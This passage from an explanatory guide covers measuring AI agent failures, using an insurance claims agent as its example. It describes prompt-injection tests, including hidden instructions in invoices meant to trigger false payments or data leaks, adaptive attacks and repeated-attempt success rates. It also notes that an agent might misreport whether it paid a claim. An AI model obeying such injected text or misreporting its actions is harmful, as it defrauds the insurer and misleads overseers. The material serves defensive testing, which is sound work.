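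An attack on a language model can be any text, and no safeguard is known to stop every prompt injection, so testers need to measure how often attacks succeed. OWASP AI Exchange sets out a nine-step procedure that starts with a collection of known attacks, taken from a public repository or a testing tool. The testers check that the collection covers the main strategies, such as overriding instructions, confusing the model about who is speaking, and encoding text to disguise it. They set aside attacks whose success the organisation would accept, but keep them in case its risk appetite changes.

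The testers then tailor the attacks to the system, because many ready-made attacks are designed to make a chatbot produce offensive or dangerous text, while a fraudster writing to the insurer wants money. They list everything the claims agent can read and do, and write attacks aimed at each. For example, they might try to get an invalid claim paid, change the bank account on a valid one, or obtain another customer's address.

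Each attack needs its own method of detecting success, and reading the agent's reply is often not enough. The agent could tell a customer that it has refused a claim after sending the payment, or announce a payment that it never made. The testers should check the records of the dummy payment service. OWASP AI Exchange advises checking for such effects where they occur, because this generally works better than scanning the model's text. If no simple rule can recognise a harmful output, a person or another model has to judge it.

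The next step is to test indirect attacks. A fraudster can hide instructions in an invoice, and a dishonest roofer can hide them in a quotation that an honest customer forwards. The testers should send these documents through the same file converter and filters as real ones, because the converter might delete the hidden text before it reaches the model. If the agent searches a document library, they should add the altered document in the normal way and check that the search finds it. Otherwise they can't tell whether the model resisted the instruction or never received it. They should also try documents that are unlikely to be the top result.

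The testers then vary the attacks, for example with synonyms or different formatting, to see whether the filters recognise only the original wording. OWASP AI Exchange gives little weight to a system's resistance to such variations, since free tools can generate them. This resistance mainly deters people who are just playing around. For agents, OWASP AI Exchange also recommends testing long conversations separately, because a model that refuses an instruction in one message may follow it after ten messages.

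The testers run each attack many times, and they also run the same claim many times without the hidden text. If the agent pays the claim in 1 of 50 runs without the hidden text and in 2 of 50 runs with it, the text may have had no effect.

Finally, the testers assess how much harm each successful attack would cause and decide whether the system passes. They repeat the procedure at least before every launch, updating the attacks each time because attack methods and the organisation's circumstances change.

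### Why a fixed set of attacks is too easy

A fixed test set contains attacks that somebody has already found, often by testing older models. Developers can train a new model to resist these attacks or add filters that block them, but a real attacker sees what failed and tries something else. Research has found that attackers who adapt to a defence can get past protections that stop known attacks.

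Attacks developed for a particular model can succeed far more often than existing ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from late 2024. The strongest attack in an existing public test succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, using some of the tasks in a simulated office. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on other tasks from the same office. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging systems, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

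The model in those tests is old, but newer models show a similar gap. The *System Card* (2026) that the AI developer Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1 in September includes both kinds of test. On a fixed set of attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 0.3% chance of success in coding tasks. Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker that the security firm Gray Swan had trained on 40 coding scenarios. With 200 attempts per scenario, Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios.

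Those two results come from different scenarios and different numbers of attempts, so their ratio has no exact meaning. Anthropic calls the second test deliberately permissive because real attackers seldom get to practise on the system they will attack, and repeated attempts may expose them. But Gray Swan had trained Shade against earlier Claude models and did not adjust it to Fable 5.1, so an attacker who adapted their method to Fable 5.1 might succeed more often.

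Fixed sets also become outdated. In July, Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Claude Opus 5. By September, the set had grown by nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the chance against the same model was 4.8%. The September tests also passed some requests to an older model, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase. Still, a company relying on the July figure would have underestimated the risk by more than half.

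### Recent results for agents

Public competitions show testers what many inventive people can do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 of the attempts, about 3.4%, succeeded. The published success rates are calculated differently and are higher, at 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones, which arrive through material from third parties. For attacks that tried to make an agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. An insurer that tested only what customers type into a chat window would miss the indirect attacks, which succeeded more often.

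The organisers also replayed selected attacks against the models. Within ten tries, the success rate approached 100% for most models, including some that were not in the competition.

A later competition produced lower success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model failed at least once. Some attacks worked only on particular models. The researchers released 95 that had succeeded against Qwen, a Chinese model, but against none of the closed models.

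Developers' own tests show how much the number of attempts affects an attacker's chance of success. The Opus 4.5 figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from a 2026 VentureBeat article. The rest come from Anthropic's system cards.

| Model | Test | Success with 1 attempt | Success with more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
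| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks selected by Gray Swan, 2025 | 4.7% | 33.6% with 10; 63% with 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent using a graphical screen, no safeguards, February 2026 | 17.8% | 78.6% with 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Fixed set, July 2026 | 3.1% | 20.0% with 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Fixed set, July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% with 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Enlarged fixed set, September 2026 | 0.4% | 3.6% with 10; 4.8% with 15 |
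| Claude Fable 5.1 | Enlarged fixed set, September 2026 | 0.1% | 0.7% with 10; 1.0% with 15 |

Models have clearly become harder to fool, but attack success rates are comparable only when they come from the same test with the same number of attempts. Even then, the comparison may be unfair if the attacks came from competitions that had targeted one of the models. Anthropic's September card therefore leaves out models that participants had attacked in those competitions.

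An attack's chance of success also depends on the type of task. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but often failed to resist attacks when it worked through a graphical screen. With 15 attempts, the September attacks on Fable 5.1 had a 4.1% chance of success when the model controlled a screen and 0.0% when it used software tools directly. The claims agent uses tools, but it also reads customers' documents, which gives attackers other openings, so the insurer can't adopt either figure.

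Safeguards around the model can make more difference than the model itself. In July, Anthropic tested agents in a web browser with ten attack attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 71 scenarios against Claude Mythos 5 and 11 against Claude Opus 5. Anthropic then added one safeguard that looks for suspicious instructions in incoming material and another that blocks dangerous actions, and no attack succeeded against either model. Ten attempts per scenario are far fewer than the 1,000 in the insurer's threat model, so a persistent fraudster might still succeed.

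CAISI's results also show why testers should report each harmful action separately. Across five malicious tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt and 80% with 25. Success rates varied widely between the tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. If the claims agent rarely sends rude emails but often pays false claims, an average could make it look safe.

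The insurer's testers could follow CAISI's approach by developing attacks with half of the invalid claims, adjusting the wording whenever the agent or a filter stopped an attack. They would then send the most successful wording 1,000 times with the other half, using the whole system and the dummy payment service. After the launch, they could rerun the known attacks whenever the developers edit the agent's instructions. This takes little effort and would show whether an old weakness has returned, but they would still need to search for new ones.

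## How are edge cases and rare failures found?

Suppose the claims agent pays twice when unusual circumstances coincide, about once in 100,000 claims. The insurer would overpay this way about twice a year. A tester who sent 10,000 randomly chosen claims would have a 90% chance of never seeing the failure, since (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. With 100,000 claims, the chance of missing it would still be 37%.

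Rare failures often require several conditions at once. Suppose 1 claim in 200 comes from an executor, 1 in 100 involves a second insurer and 1 in 25 has an unreadable photo. If these are unrelated, all three coincide in 1 claim in 500,000, or once every two and a half years at 200,000 claims a year. Nearly all the claims in a random test are ordinary, so testers have to create the unusual ones.

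### Combining unusual conditions

The simplest approach is to list the features of a claim that can vary, such as the claimant, the cause of damage and the quality of the photo, then combine them. The number of combinations grows quickly. Eight features with five possible values each give 390,625 combinations. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, calculate that running that many tests at five seconds each would take more than 20 days.

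Testers can instead require every pair of values from different features to appear together in at least one test. Eight features with five values each have 700 such pairs, but each claim contains 28 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen claims can cover them all. Covering every combination of four values would take at least 625 claims. Either set can still miss failures that require a larger combination, such as three particular values when the tests cover only pairs. Testers also have to exclude impossible combinations, such as a policyholder who has died but is recorded as the caller.

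Sorokin's team, from the Technical University of Munich and BMW, compared four-way combinations with random tests. On an open-source assistant that controls a car's windows, lights and heating, the combinations exposed an average of 46 to 66 failures in two hours, depending on the model, and random tests exposed 16 to 40. On an open-source navigation assistant, the combinations did no better than random tests.

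### Changing a claim without changing the answer

Another problem with unusual claims is that nobody has agreed on the right decisions. Senior handlers could decide a few dozen but not 50,000. The contrastive tests described earlier don't need agreed answers, because they are a form of metamorphic testing, which checks how the answers to related inputs compare. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed this method in 1998. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, gives the example of a program that squares numbers. The program should return the same result for a number and its negative.

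The general form of such a test is a metamorphic relation:

if Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) holds, then Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)) should hold

Here Rᵢ describes how the two inputs are related, and Rₒ describes how the outputs should be related. If x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, the agent should pay the same amount for both. Other relations require the outputs to differ. If the tester moves the date of the leak to before the policy began, the payment should fall to zero. Once someone has written a relation, a program can apply it to every claim in the insurer's files.

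In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier research and applied 36 of them to three language models from 2023 and 2024. In about 560,000 tests, the models broke the relations 18% of the time on average. The rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

The researchers checked more than 900 of those failures by hand and found that only 62% were genuine. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the team's software, puts the share of false alarms between 0% and 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the input too much or too little. One test misspelt "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile and still expected the same answer. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) similarly points out that replacing 5%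 of a document collection with noise may leave its meaning intact, while replacing 95% probably won't.

Metamorphic tests also miss mistakes that a system makes consistently. An agent that refused every claim would pass every paraphrase test. In about 27% of the tests by Cho and colleagues, the model satisfied the relation even though its original answer was wrong. In another 11%, the original answer was right but the relation failed, so an ordinary test of the original question would have missed the failure. Using both kinds of test therefore finds more failures than using either alone.

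de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, found a similar gap between consistency and quality. They reworded 19 science problems, reordered the facts and added context, then measured how closely seven models' solutions matched reference solutions. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the most stable, with its score changing by less than 0.05 in 79.6% of cases. But its average score was only 0.514, while Hermes-4-70B scored 0.667 and was stable in just 50.7% of cases. With only 19 problems, the exact ranking means little. The study's design included a useful control, in which the researchers also ran each problem unchanged to see how much the answers varied by chance.

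For insurance, changes that should alter the answer may be more revealing. *InsClaimBench* (2026) contains 3,780 motor, property and health claims, most of them made by changing selected facts in an otherwise identical claim. Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, correctly decided whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases. The benchmark also tests three intermediate judgements, such as whether the policy covers the cause of the loss. When the models had judged the original claim correctly and a changed fact should have reversed one of these judgements, they failed to reverse it 29% to 40% of the time. Some reached the right payment decision despite a wrong intermediate judgement, which a test of payment decisions alone would not detect.

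A language model wrote these claims to test particular rules, so the insurer shouldn't expect the same error rates on its ordinary mail. But human experts made the right payment decision on about 97% of a sample of the claims, so ambiguous claims can't explain most of the models' errors.

Testers also have to avoid counting ten paraphrases of one claim as ten independent claims. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026), a study of models for electricity grids, recommends treating such variants as repeated measurements of one case.

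### Using earlier results to choose the next test

A guided search uses the results of each test to choose the next ones. In Sorokin and colleagues' method, each test begins as a list of features, such as "Italian restaurant", "rated 4" and "polite". A language model turns the list into a request, and the assistant under test answers it. The researchers score the answer partly by comparing it with the request and partly by having another language model judge it. The search keeps the tests with the worst scores, swaps features between them, changes a few at random and repeats the process.

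This search found an average of 209 failures in two hours on the open-source navigation assistant running GPT-5, compared with 56 for random tests and 49 for four-way combinations. It did better than both in most of the 18 setups tested, but on BMW's car-control prototype it had a clear advantage with only one of three models. Some of the failures may be mistakes by the judge, whose F1 score against human ratings was 0.96 for car control but only 0.71 for navigation.

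A guided search tends to find the same failure again and again, so the team tried a version that rewards tests for being unlike earlier failures and replaces some passing tests with very different ones. This version usually found fewer but more varied failures. In samples of equal size, its failures covered 78% of the known types on average, compared with 72% for the original search. Random tests also covered 78%, but found far fewer failures overall.

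Variety matters because 200 failures may have only one cause. *ProbeLLM* (2026) distinguishes a failure case (one wrong answer) from a failure mode (a recurring pattern of wrong answers with a common cause). Zhang and colleagues group similar mistakes into clusters and use the number of clusters to estimate how many underlying faults there are. If 180 of the insurer's failures involve duplicate invoices, one repair might remove them all, and the other 20 may deserve more of the developers' attention.

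Guidance can also help testers find a group of cases that a system handles poorly. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) simulated a model that was worse at advanced chemistry than at other science questions. Methods that chose questions based on earlier answers detected the weakness much more reliably than methods that fixed their samples in advance.

### The most likely path to a collision

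Some failures develop over a sequence of events. Starting in 2015, Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and others developed adaptive stress testing to find such sequences in ACAS X, a system that warns pilots when aircraft are on course to collide. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adaptive Stress Testing* how they tested prototypes for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

The simulator models the aircraft, their sensors, the warning system and the pilots, one second at a time. In encounters between two aircraft, the starting positions come from a statistical model of American air traffic built from radar data. In encounters between three, the aircraft start at equal angles around a circle and head for its centre, with speeds and altitudes drawn at random from set ranges. A search algorithm then controls the simulation's random events, which in these tests were how the pilots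 turned, climbed and changed speed when they were not following a warning. The algorithm has no access to the inner workings of the warning system. It receives only how likely each event was, how close the aircraft came, and whether they had a near mid-air collision, defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The algorithm uses reinforcement learning, which means that it learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible:

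- for each step along the way, it receives log p(x | s), where p(x | s) is the probability of event x in situation s
- if the simulation ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus, R_E
- if the simulation ends without one, it receives −d, where d is the miss distance

The miss distance guides the algorithm towards a failure, because a near miss scores better than a wide one. Once the algorithm finds a failure, it can raise its reward only by finding a more likely way to cause one. A higher sum of the logarithms means a more likely sequence, because adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives the likelihood of the whole sequence.

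Lee and colleagues look for the most likely failure because almost any system can fail if its surroundings are hostile enough. No self-driving car can avoid an oncoming driver who swerves into its lane at the last moment. Finding such a crash doesn't help engineers much, but they may be able to prevent one caused by three fairly common events.

The same reasoning applies to the claims agent. Suppose it pays twice if a customer resends an email (1 chance in 20) while the payment record is delayed (1 in 50). It also pays twice if engineers restore an old database in the middle of a claim (1 in 1,000,000). The first sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a log-likelihood of −3.0 − 3.9 = −6.9. The second has a log-likelihood of −13.8, so the search ranks the first higher, and developers should give it priority too. The method is less suitable for fraud, because fraud has no natural frequency.

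In 100 encounters between two aircraft, the search found 18 near collisions. Random simulation with the same computing time found none in a comparable set of encounters. In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the first pilot took to respond to a warning, so the instruction to climb brought them closer together. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, the search found 25 near collisions. In some of these, the system gave all three aircraft the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

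The team also ran ACAS X side by side with its predecessor, TCAS, and used the search to look for encounters in which only one failed. With 2,700 starting positions for each comparison, the search found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS did. An insurer could use the same method before replacing an old AI agent, to find claims that only the new one gets wrong.

If the search finds no failure, that doesn't prove none is possible from that starting position, because the algorithm may have missed one. The likelihoods are also only as accurate as the model used to calculate them. Lee and colleagues judged that some of the sudden manoeuvres in their results were rarer in real flying than their model predicted.

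Researchers have since applied the method elsewhere. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) used a neural network to guide the search and found failures that were more likely to occur than those the earlier algorithm found. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), which GE supported, found a predicted flight path in which a curve continued about three nautical miles past its intended end.

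### Estimating a rare failure with fewer runs

The search that found 18 near collisions in 100 encounters deliberately steered the aircraft towards each other, so 18% isn't an estimate of how often ACAS X fails. In random simulations of almost six million encounters, the estimated risk for a later version was about 0.017%. Testers who want to concentrate on dangerous conditions and still estimate a rate can use importance sampling, which corrects for how much more often those conditions occur in the test than in reality.

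Suppose a system fails whenever some measure of stress, x, exceeds 4, and x follows the standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The true failure probability, p, is about 0.0000317. With plain random sampling, the number of runs needed for a relative error of 10% is

n = (1 − p) ÷ (p × 0.1²) ≈ 3.2 million

Most of those runs are wasted on values near 0. The testers can instead draw x from a normal distribution centred on 4, so that about half the runs fail. They then multiply each failure by a weight, which is the probability density of x in reality divided by its density in the test:

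w(x) = φ(x) ÷ φ(x − 4) = e^(8 − 4x)

where φ is the standard normal density. Five runs might look like this:

| Value drawn | Failure? | Weight | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | No | 0.0123 | 0 |
| 3.7 | No | 0.00111 | 0 |
| 4.2 | Yes | 0.000151 | 0.000151 |
| 4.6 | Yes | 0.0000304 | 0.0000304 |
| 5.3 | Yes | 0.0000019 | 0.0000019 |

The contributions add up to 0.000183. Dividing by all five runs gives an estimate of 0.0000366, which is close to the true value only by luck. Importance sampling needs about 450 runs to reach a relative error of 10%, and plain sampling needs roughly 7,000 times as many.

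The reduction in runs depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the system also fails when x is below −4. The true probability is then twice as high, but a test centred on 4 will almost never draw a value that low. After 450 runs, the testers would report half the true rate with an apparent error of only 10%, and they could not detect the mistake from their data.

Testing conditions that are too extreme also makes the estimate unreliable. If the testers centred their runs on 8, nearly every run would fail, but more than half the time, none of the 450 runs would land between 4 and 5, where 99% of real failures occur. The estimate would then be far too low, even though so many failures might look like success. Getting the relative error down to 10% would take about 1.1 million runs.

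For the claims agent, each weight can be a claim type's share of real claims divided by its share of the test, as it was for the storm claims. At the rates assumed earlier, 1 claim in 20,000 comes from an executor and involves a second insurer. If the testers make these claims half of their test, each one gets a weight of 0.00005 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0001. If the agent gets 20% of them wrong, they add 0.001 percentage points to its overall error rate, or two mistakes a year. The testers need a reliable figure for how common these claims are, because doubling it would double the estimate of the mistakes they add.

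### When several models fail together

An organisation may test each of its models separately and miss failures that arise when they interact. *A Performance Analyzer for a Public Cloud's ML-Augmented VM Allocator* (Bostandoost, Namyar and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem at a large cloud provider. The provider's allocator places virtual machines, which are simulated computers, on physical servers. It uses one model to predict whether a virtual machine will use a lot of processing power and another to predict whether it will run for more than two hours. If the allocator underestimates demand, it puts too many virtual machines on one server and later has to move some of them while they are running.

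The provider's existing evaluator replayed past requests. The researchers built a tool called Sanjesh that searches for damaging combinations in two phases. In the first, it looks for the sequence of predictions that most increases the gap between the real allocator and an imaginary one with perfect predictions:

maximise H′(I′) − H(I)

Here I′ is the set of predictions, I is the set of correct answers, and H′ and H are the numbers of overloaded servers that result from each. Without further limits, the search would make every prediction wrong, so Sanjesh keeps each model's accuracy, and the rate at which the models err together, within ranges based on production records. For example, if a model is right 70% of the time, the search might have to give it six to eight correct predictions out of ten.

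Even with these limits, the software found no answer in 24 hours for a sequence of 200 virtual machines. Sanjesh therefore works through the sequence five machines at a time, carrying the state of the servers forward.

The second phase looks for requests that would make the full models produce those predictions. This is difficult because the models share inputs, such as the size of the virtual machine and its arrival time, so a single request has to produce the target prediction from both. Sanjesh starts with simplified versions of the models that make the target predictions easier to reach. If no request works even then, it rules the predictions out. Otherwise, it checks the request on the full models and adds detail to the simplified versions where their results differ.

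Sanjesh found scenarios with up to four times as many overloaded servers as the existing evaluator had found. In a typical run, it beat the best of three other search methods by a factor of 1.6. When the researchers shuffled the order of the requests, the ratio to the evaluator's result fell only from 4 to about 3.5, so the mix of requests mattered more than their order. When they kept only the virtual machines that appeared in the production records and filled the gaps with other real ones, the overload was still about twice what the evaluator had found.

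According to the paper, 46% of the high-risk feature combinations appeared in the production records. In another passage, the same figure refers to sequences that closely matched recorded ones, with arrival times differing by less than 20 minutes. In either case, many of the elements already existed, but the evaluator had not tried them in the most harmful arrangement. The remaining 54% are less certain, and engineers would have to judge whether they could occur.

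The results also showed that the model predicting processing power was the one to improve. Its errors caused up to six times as much overload as errors from a prototype model that predicted memory use. Errors in predicting running time had no effect when the other predictions were correct. Making the processing-power model 10% more accurate would halve the overload in the worst cases that Sanjesh found.

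The study covers one allocator and three weekdays in July 2024, so it can't show how the system would behave during a seasonal peak. The fourfold figure came from a search for bad cases, so the provider shouldn't treat it as a forecast of an ordinary day.

The insurer could use a similar search if its agent relied on both the photo classifier and the fraud model. Each might make an acceptable number of mistakes alone, but a false claim would get through most easily when both were wrong about it. The testers could measure how often the two models err on the same claims, then search for combinations of photo quality, claim size and customer history that make these shared errors more common. Bostandoost and colleagues recommend adding the scenarios found by such a search to the tests every new version must pass.

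## How are test results turned into failure rates?

The head of claims will let the agent handle storm claims if it gets no more than 3% of them wrong. Suppose the developers improve the agent after its 8% result, and the testers then send it 600 new storm claims. It gets 18 of them wrong, which is exactly 3%. The head of claims still can't be sure that the agent meets the limit, because it might have made 12 mistakes or 25 on a different 600 claims.

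### How much 600 claims can show

Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For failure rates, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of tests, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 18 mistakes in 600 claims, the interval runs from 1.9% to 4.7%. If the testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The agent's true rate may therefore be well within the limit or more than 50% above it.

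Testing more claims narrows the interval, but slowly. With 300 mistakes in 10,000 claims, it would run from 2.7% to 3.4%. That interval is about four times narrower, but it requires testing nearly 17 times as many claims.

The head of claims also has to decide what "no more than 3%" means. If the whole interval must lie below 3%, the agent can make at most nine mistakes in 600 claims. An agent with a true error rate of 2% would fail that test about three times in four, and staff would keep handling claims they could have left to it. If only the observed rate must be 3% or less, an agent with a true rate of 4% would pass about one time in eight. A larger test makes both kinds of wrong decision less likely.

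Even if no test fails, the true failure rate may be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 tests, that chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below roughly 0.1%. On 200,000 claims a year, a rate of 0.1% would mean 200 failures. In general, the 95% upper limit after n tests with no failures is about 3 ÷ n. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, the testers would need about 300,000 tests with no failures, which is more than the number of claims the agent settles in a year.

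### When the claims are not independent

These calculations assume that each claim is an independent draw from the claims the insurer cares about. Suppose the 600 test claims were really 60 claims, each reworded in ten ways. An agent that misreads one version will probably misread several others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of versions of each claim and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 600 claims carry about as much information as 109 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 1.1% and 8.1%. Storms cause a similar problem. The insurer's test claims come from only three storms, so even 10,000 of them can't show how much the error rate varies from one storm to the next.

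The right interval also depends on what the testers want to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy has wider intervals because other questions could have given a different result. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The head of claims needs the generalised figure because the agent will handle new claims, not the ones in the test.

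Running each claim several times makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't replace testing more claims. Repeated runs also show where the errors come from. Keller and colleagues analysed results from 22 leading models with a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. A model's answers to a single question varied more on the fallacies than on the tables, where it tended to get the same question right or wrong every time.

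An insurer would respond differently to the two patterns. If the agent always fails on the same 3% of claims, the developers can look for what those claims have in common. If it fails on every claim 3% of the time, there is no such group to find, and a second check on each decision may help more. The mixed model needs more assumptions than a simple average, but it offers ways to test some of them.

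NIST is also preparing general guidance on automated tests of language models and agents. It published a draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and took comments until the end of March 2026. In the draft, NIST asks evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid overgeneralising, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026).

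### One attempt or a thousand

Testers usually report attacks as an attack success rate, the share of attack goals that the attacker reached within a stated number of attempts per goal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The number 392 comes from a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported that an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, while an older attack, GCG, succeeded on 31%. For each request, Generation Exploitation took eight answers under each of 49 model settings and kept the most promising of the 392, whereas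 GCG got a single answer. The extra attempts could account for some or all of the difference.

To see how far repetition alone can go, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues and sent them, undisguised, to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that study. They sampled 50 answers to each request at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 attack methods in the original study had reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but repeating the requests did about as well as some elaborate attacks.

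Newer open models are also more likely to give at least one harmful answer when a request is repeated. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 undisguised harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of 10,000 sampled answers was harmful for 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

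Small changes in wording also affected the chance of a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, but an ordinary paraphrase raised the chance to 19%. Testers who run one wording thousands of times may therefore learn little about how the model responds to other wordings.

For the insurer, the right measure depends on the harm. Each false payment costs money, so the insurer needs to know how many a fraudster can expect to get. Leaking another customer's medical details is serious even once, so the measure there is the chance of at least one leak. If each email had a 0.1% chance of causing a leak, 1,000 emails would have a 63% chance of causing at least one.

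### Why the formula often gives the wrong answer

Testers can't just put an average success rate into the formula, because some goals are much easier to reach than others. Suppose 100 attacks have an average success rate of 1%. If each works 1% of the time, nearly all will have succeeded after 392 attempts. If one always works and the other 99 never do, only that one will have succeeded after the same number of attempts. Real results tend to lie between these extremes. In Anthropic's July tests, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt. The formula would predict 38% with 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%.

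Using a separate measured rate for each goal causes the opposite error. If an attack fails in all 100 attempts, its measured success rate is zero, so the formula predicts that it will never work. Its true rate might be 0.5%, in which case it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by estimating how the success rates vary across goals. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. One of its parameters, α, determines how fast the remaining goals fall as attempts increase. To get from a test with n attempts per goal to a larger number N, they use

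success rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − success rate at n) × (n ÷ N)^α

Suppose the insurer's testers try each of their invalid claims 100 times, get at least one false payment on 40% of them, and estimate α at 0.3. They would then predict that 1,000 attempts per claim would produce at least one false payment on 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^0.3, or about 70%, of the claims.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, and their predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. The usual formula, applied to each request's measured rate, was off by an average of 12.04 points. In one case the true success rate was 92.6%, while the usual formula predicted 77.2% and their method predicted 89.4%. The parameters apply only to the attack, model, judge and set of requests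 that produced them, so the insurer would have to estimate its own.

The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters letters and capitals did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. A tester who picks the best attack after one attempt may therefore use the remaining attempts on one that is less effective over many tries.

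### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for meaningfully comparing attack success rates. One is conceptual coherence, which means the rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. It would be a mistake to call a new medical treatment better because more patients survived two years with it than survived three years with the old one. Comparing the best of 392 answers with a single answer is the same mistake.

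The other condition is measurement validity, which means that the test accurately measures what it is meant to measure. Some tests don't meet this condition because their "harmful" requests are harmless. The 160 requests from Chu and colleagues included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A model that gives useful answers to harmless requests therefore looks unsafe. The insurer's attack test would have a similar problem if some of its supposedly invalid claims were valid, because correctly paying them would count as a successful attack.

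Even with the right requests and the same number of attempts, a measured failure rate can be wrong if the judge (the person, rule or model that decides what counts as a failure) makes mistakes.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

For false payments, the testers have an almost perfect judge in the records of the dummy payment service. Storm claims are harder. Senior handlers can't decide 10,000 of them, so the testers might use a language model as the judge. It will miss some of the agent's mistakes and object to some correct decisions. Chouldechova and colleagues give the resulting rate as

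observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real failures that the judge recognises. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly counts as failures. Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

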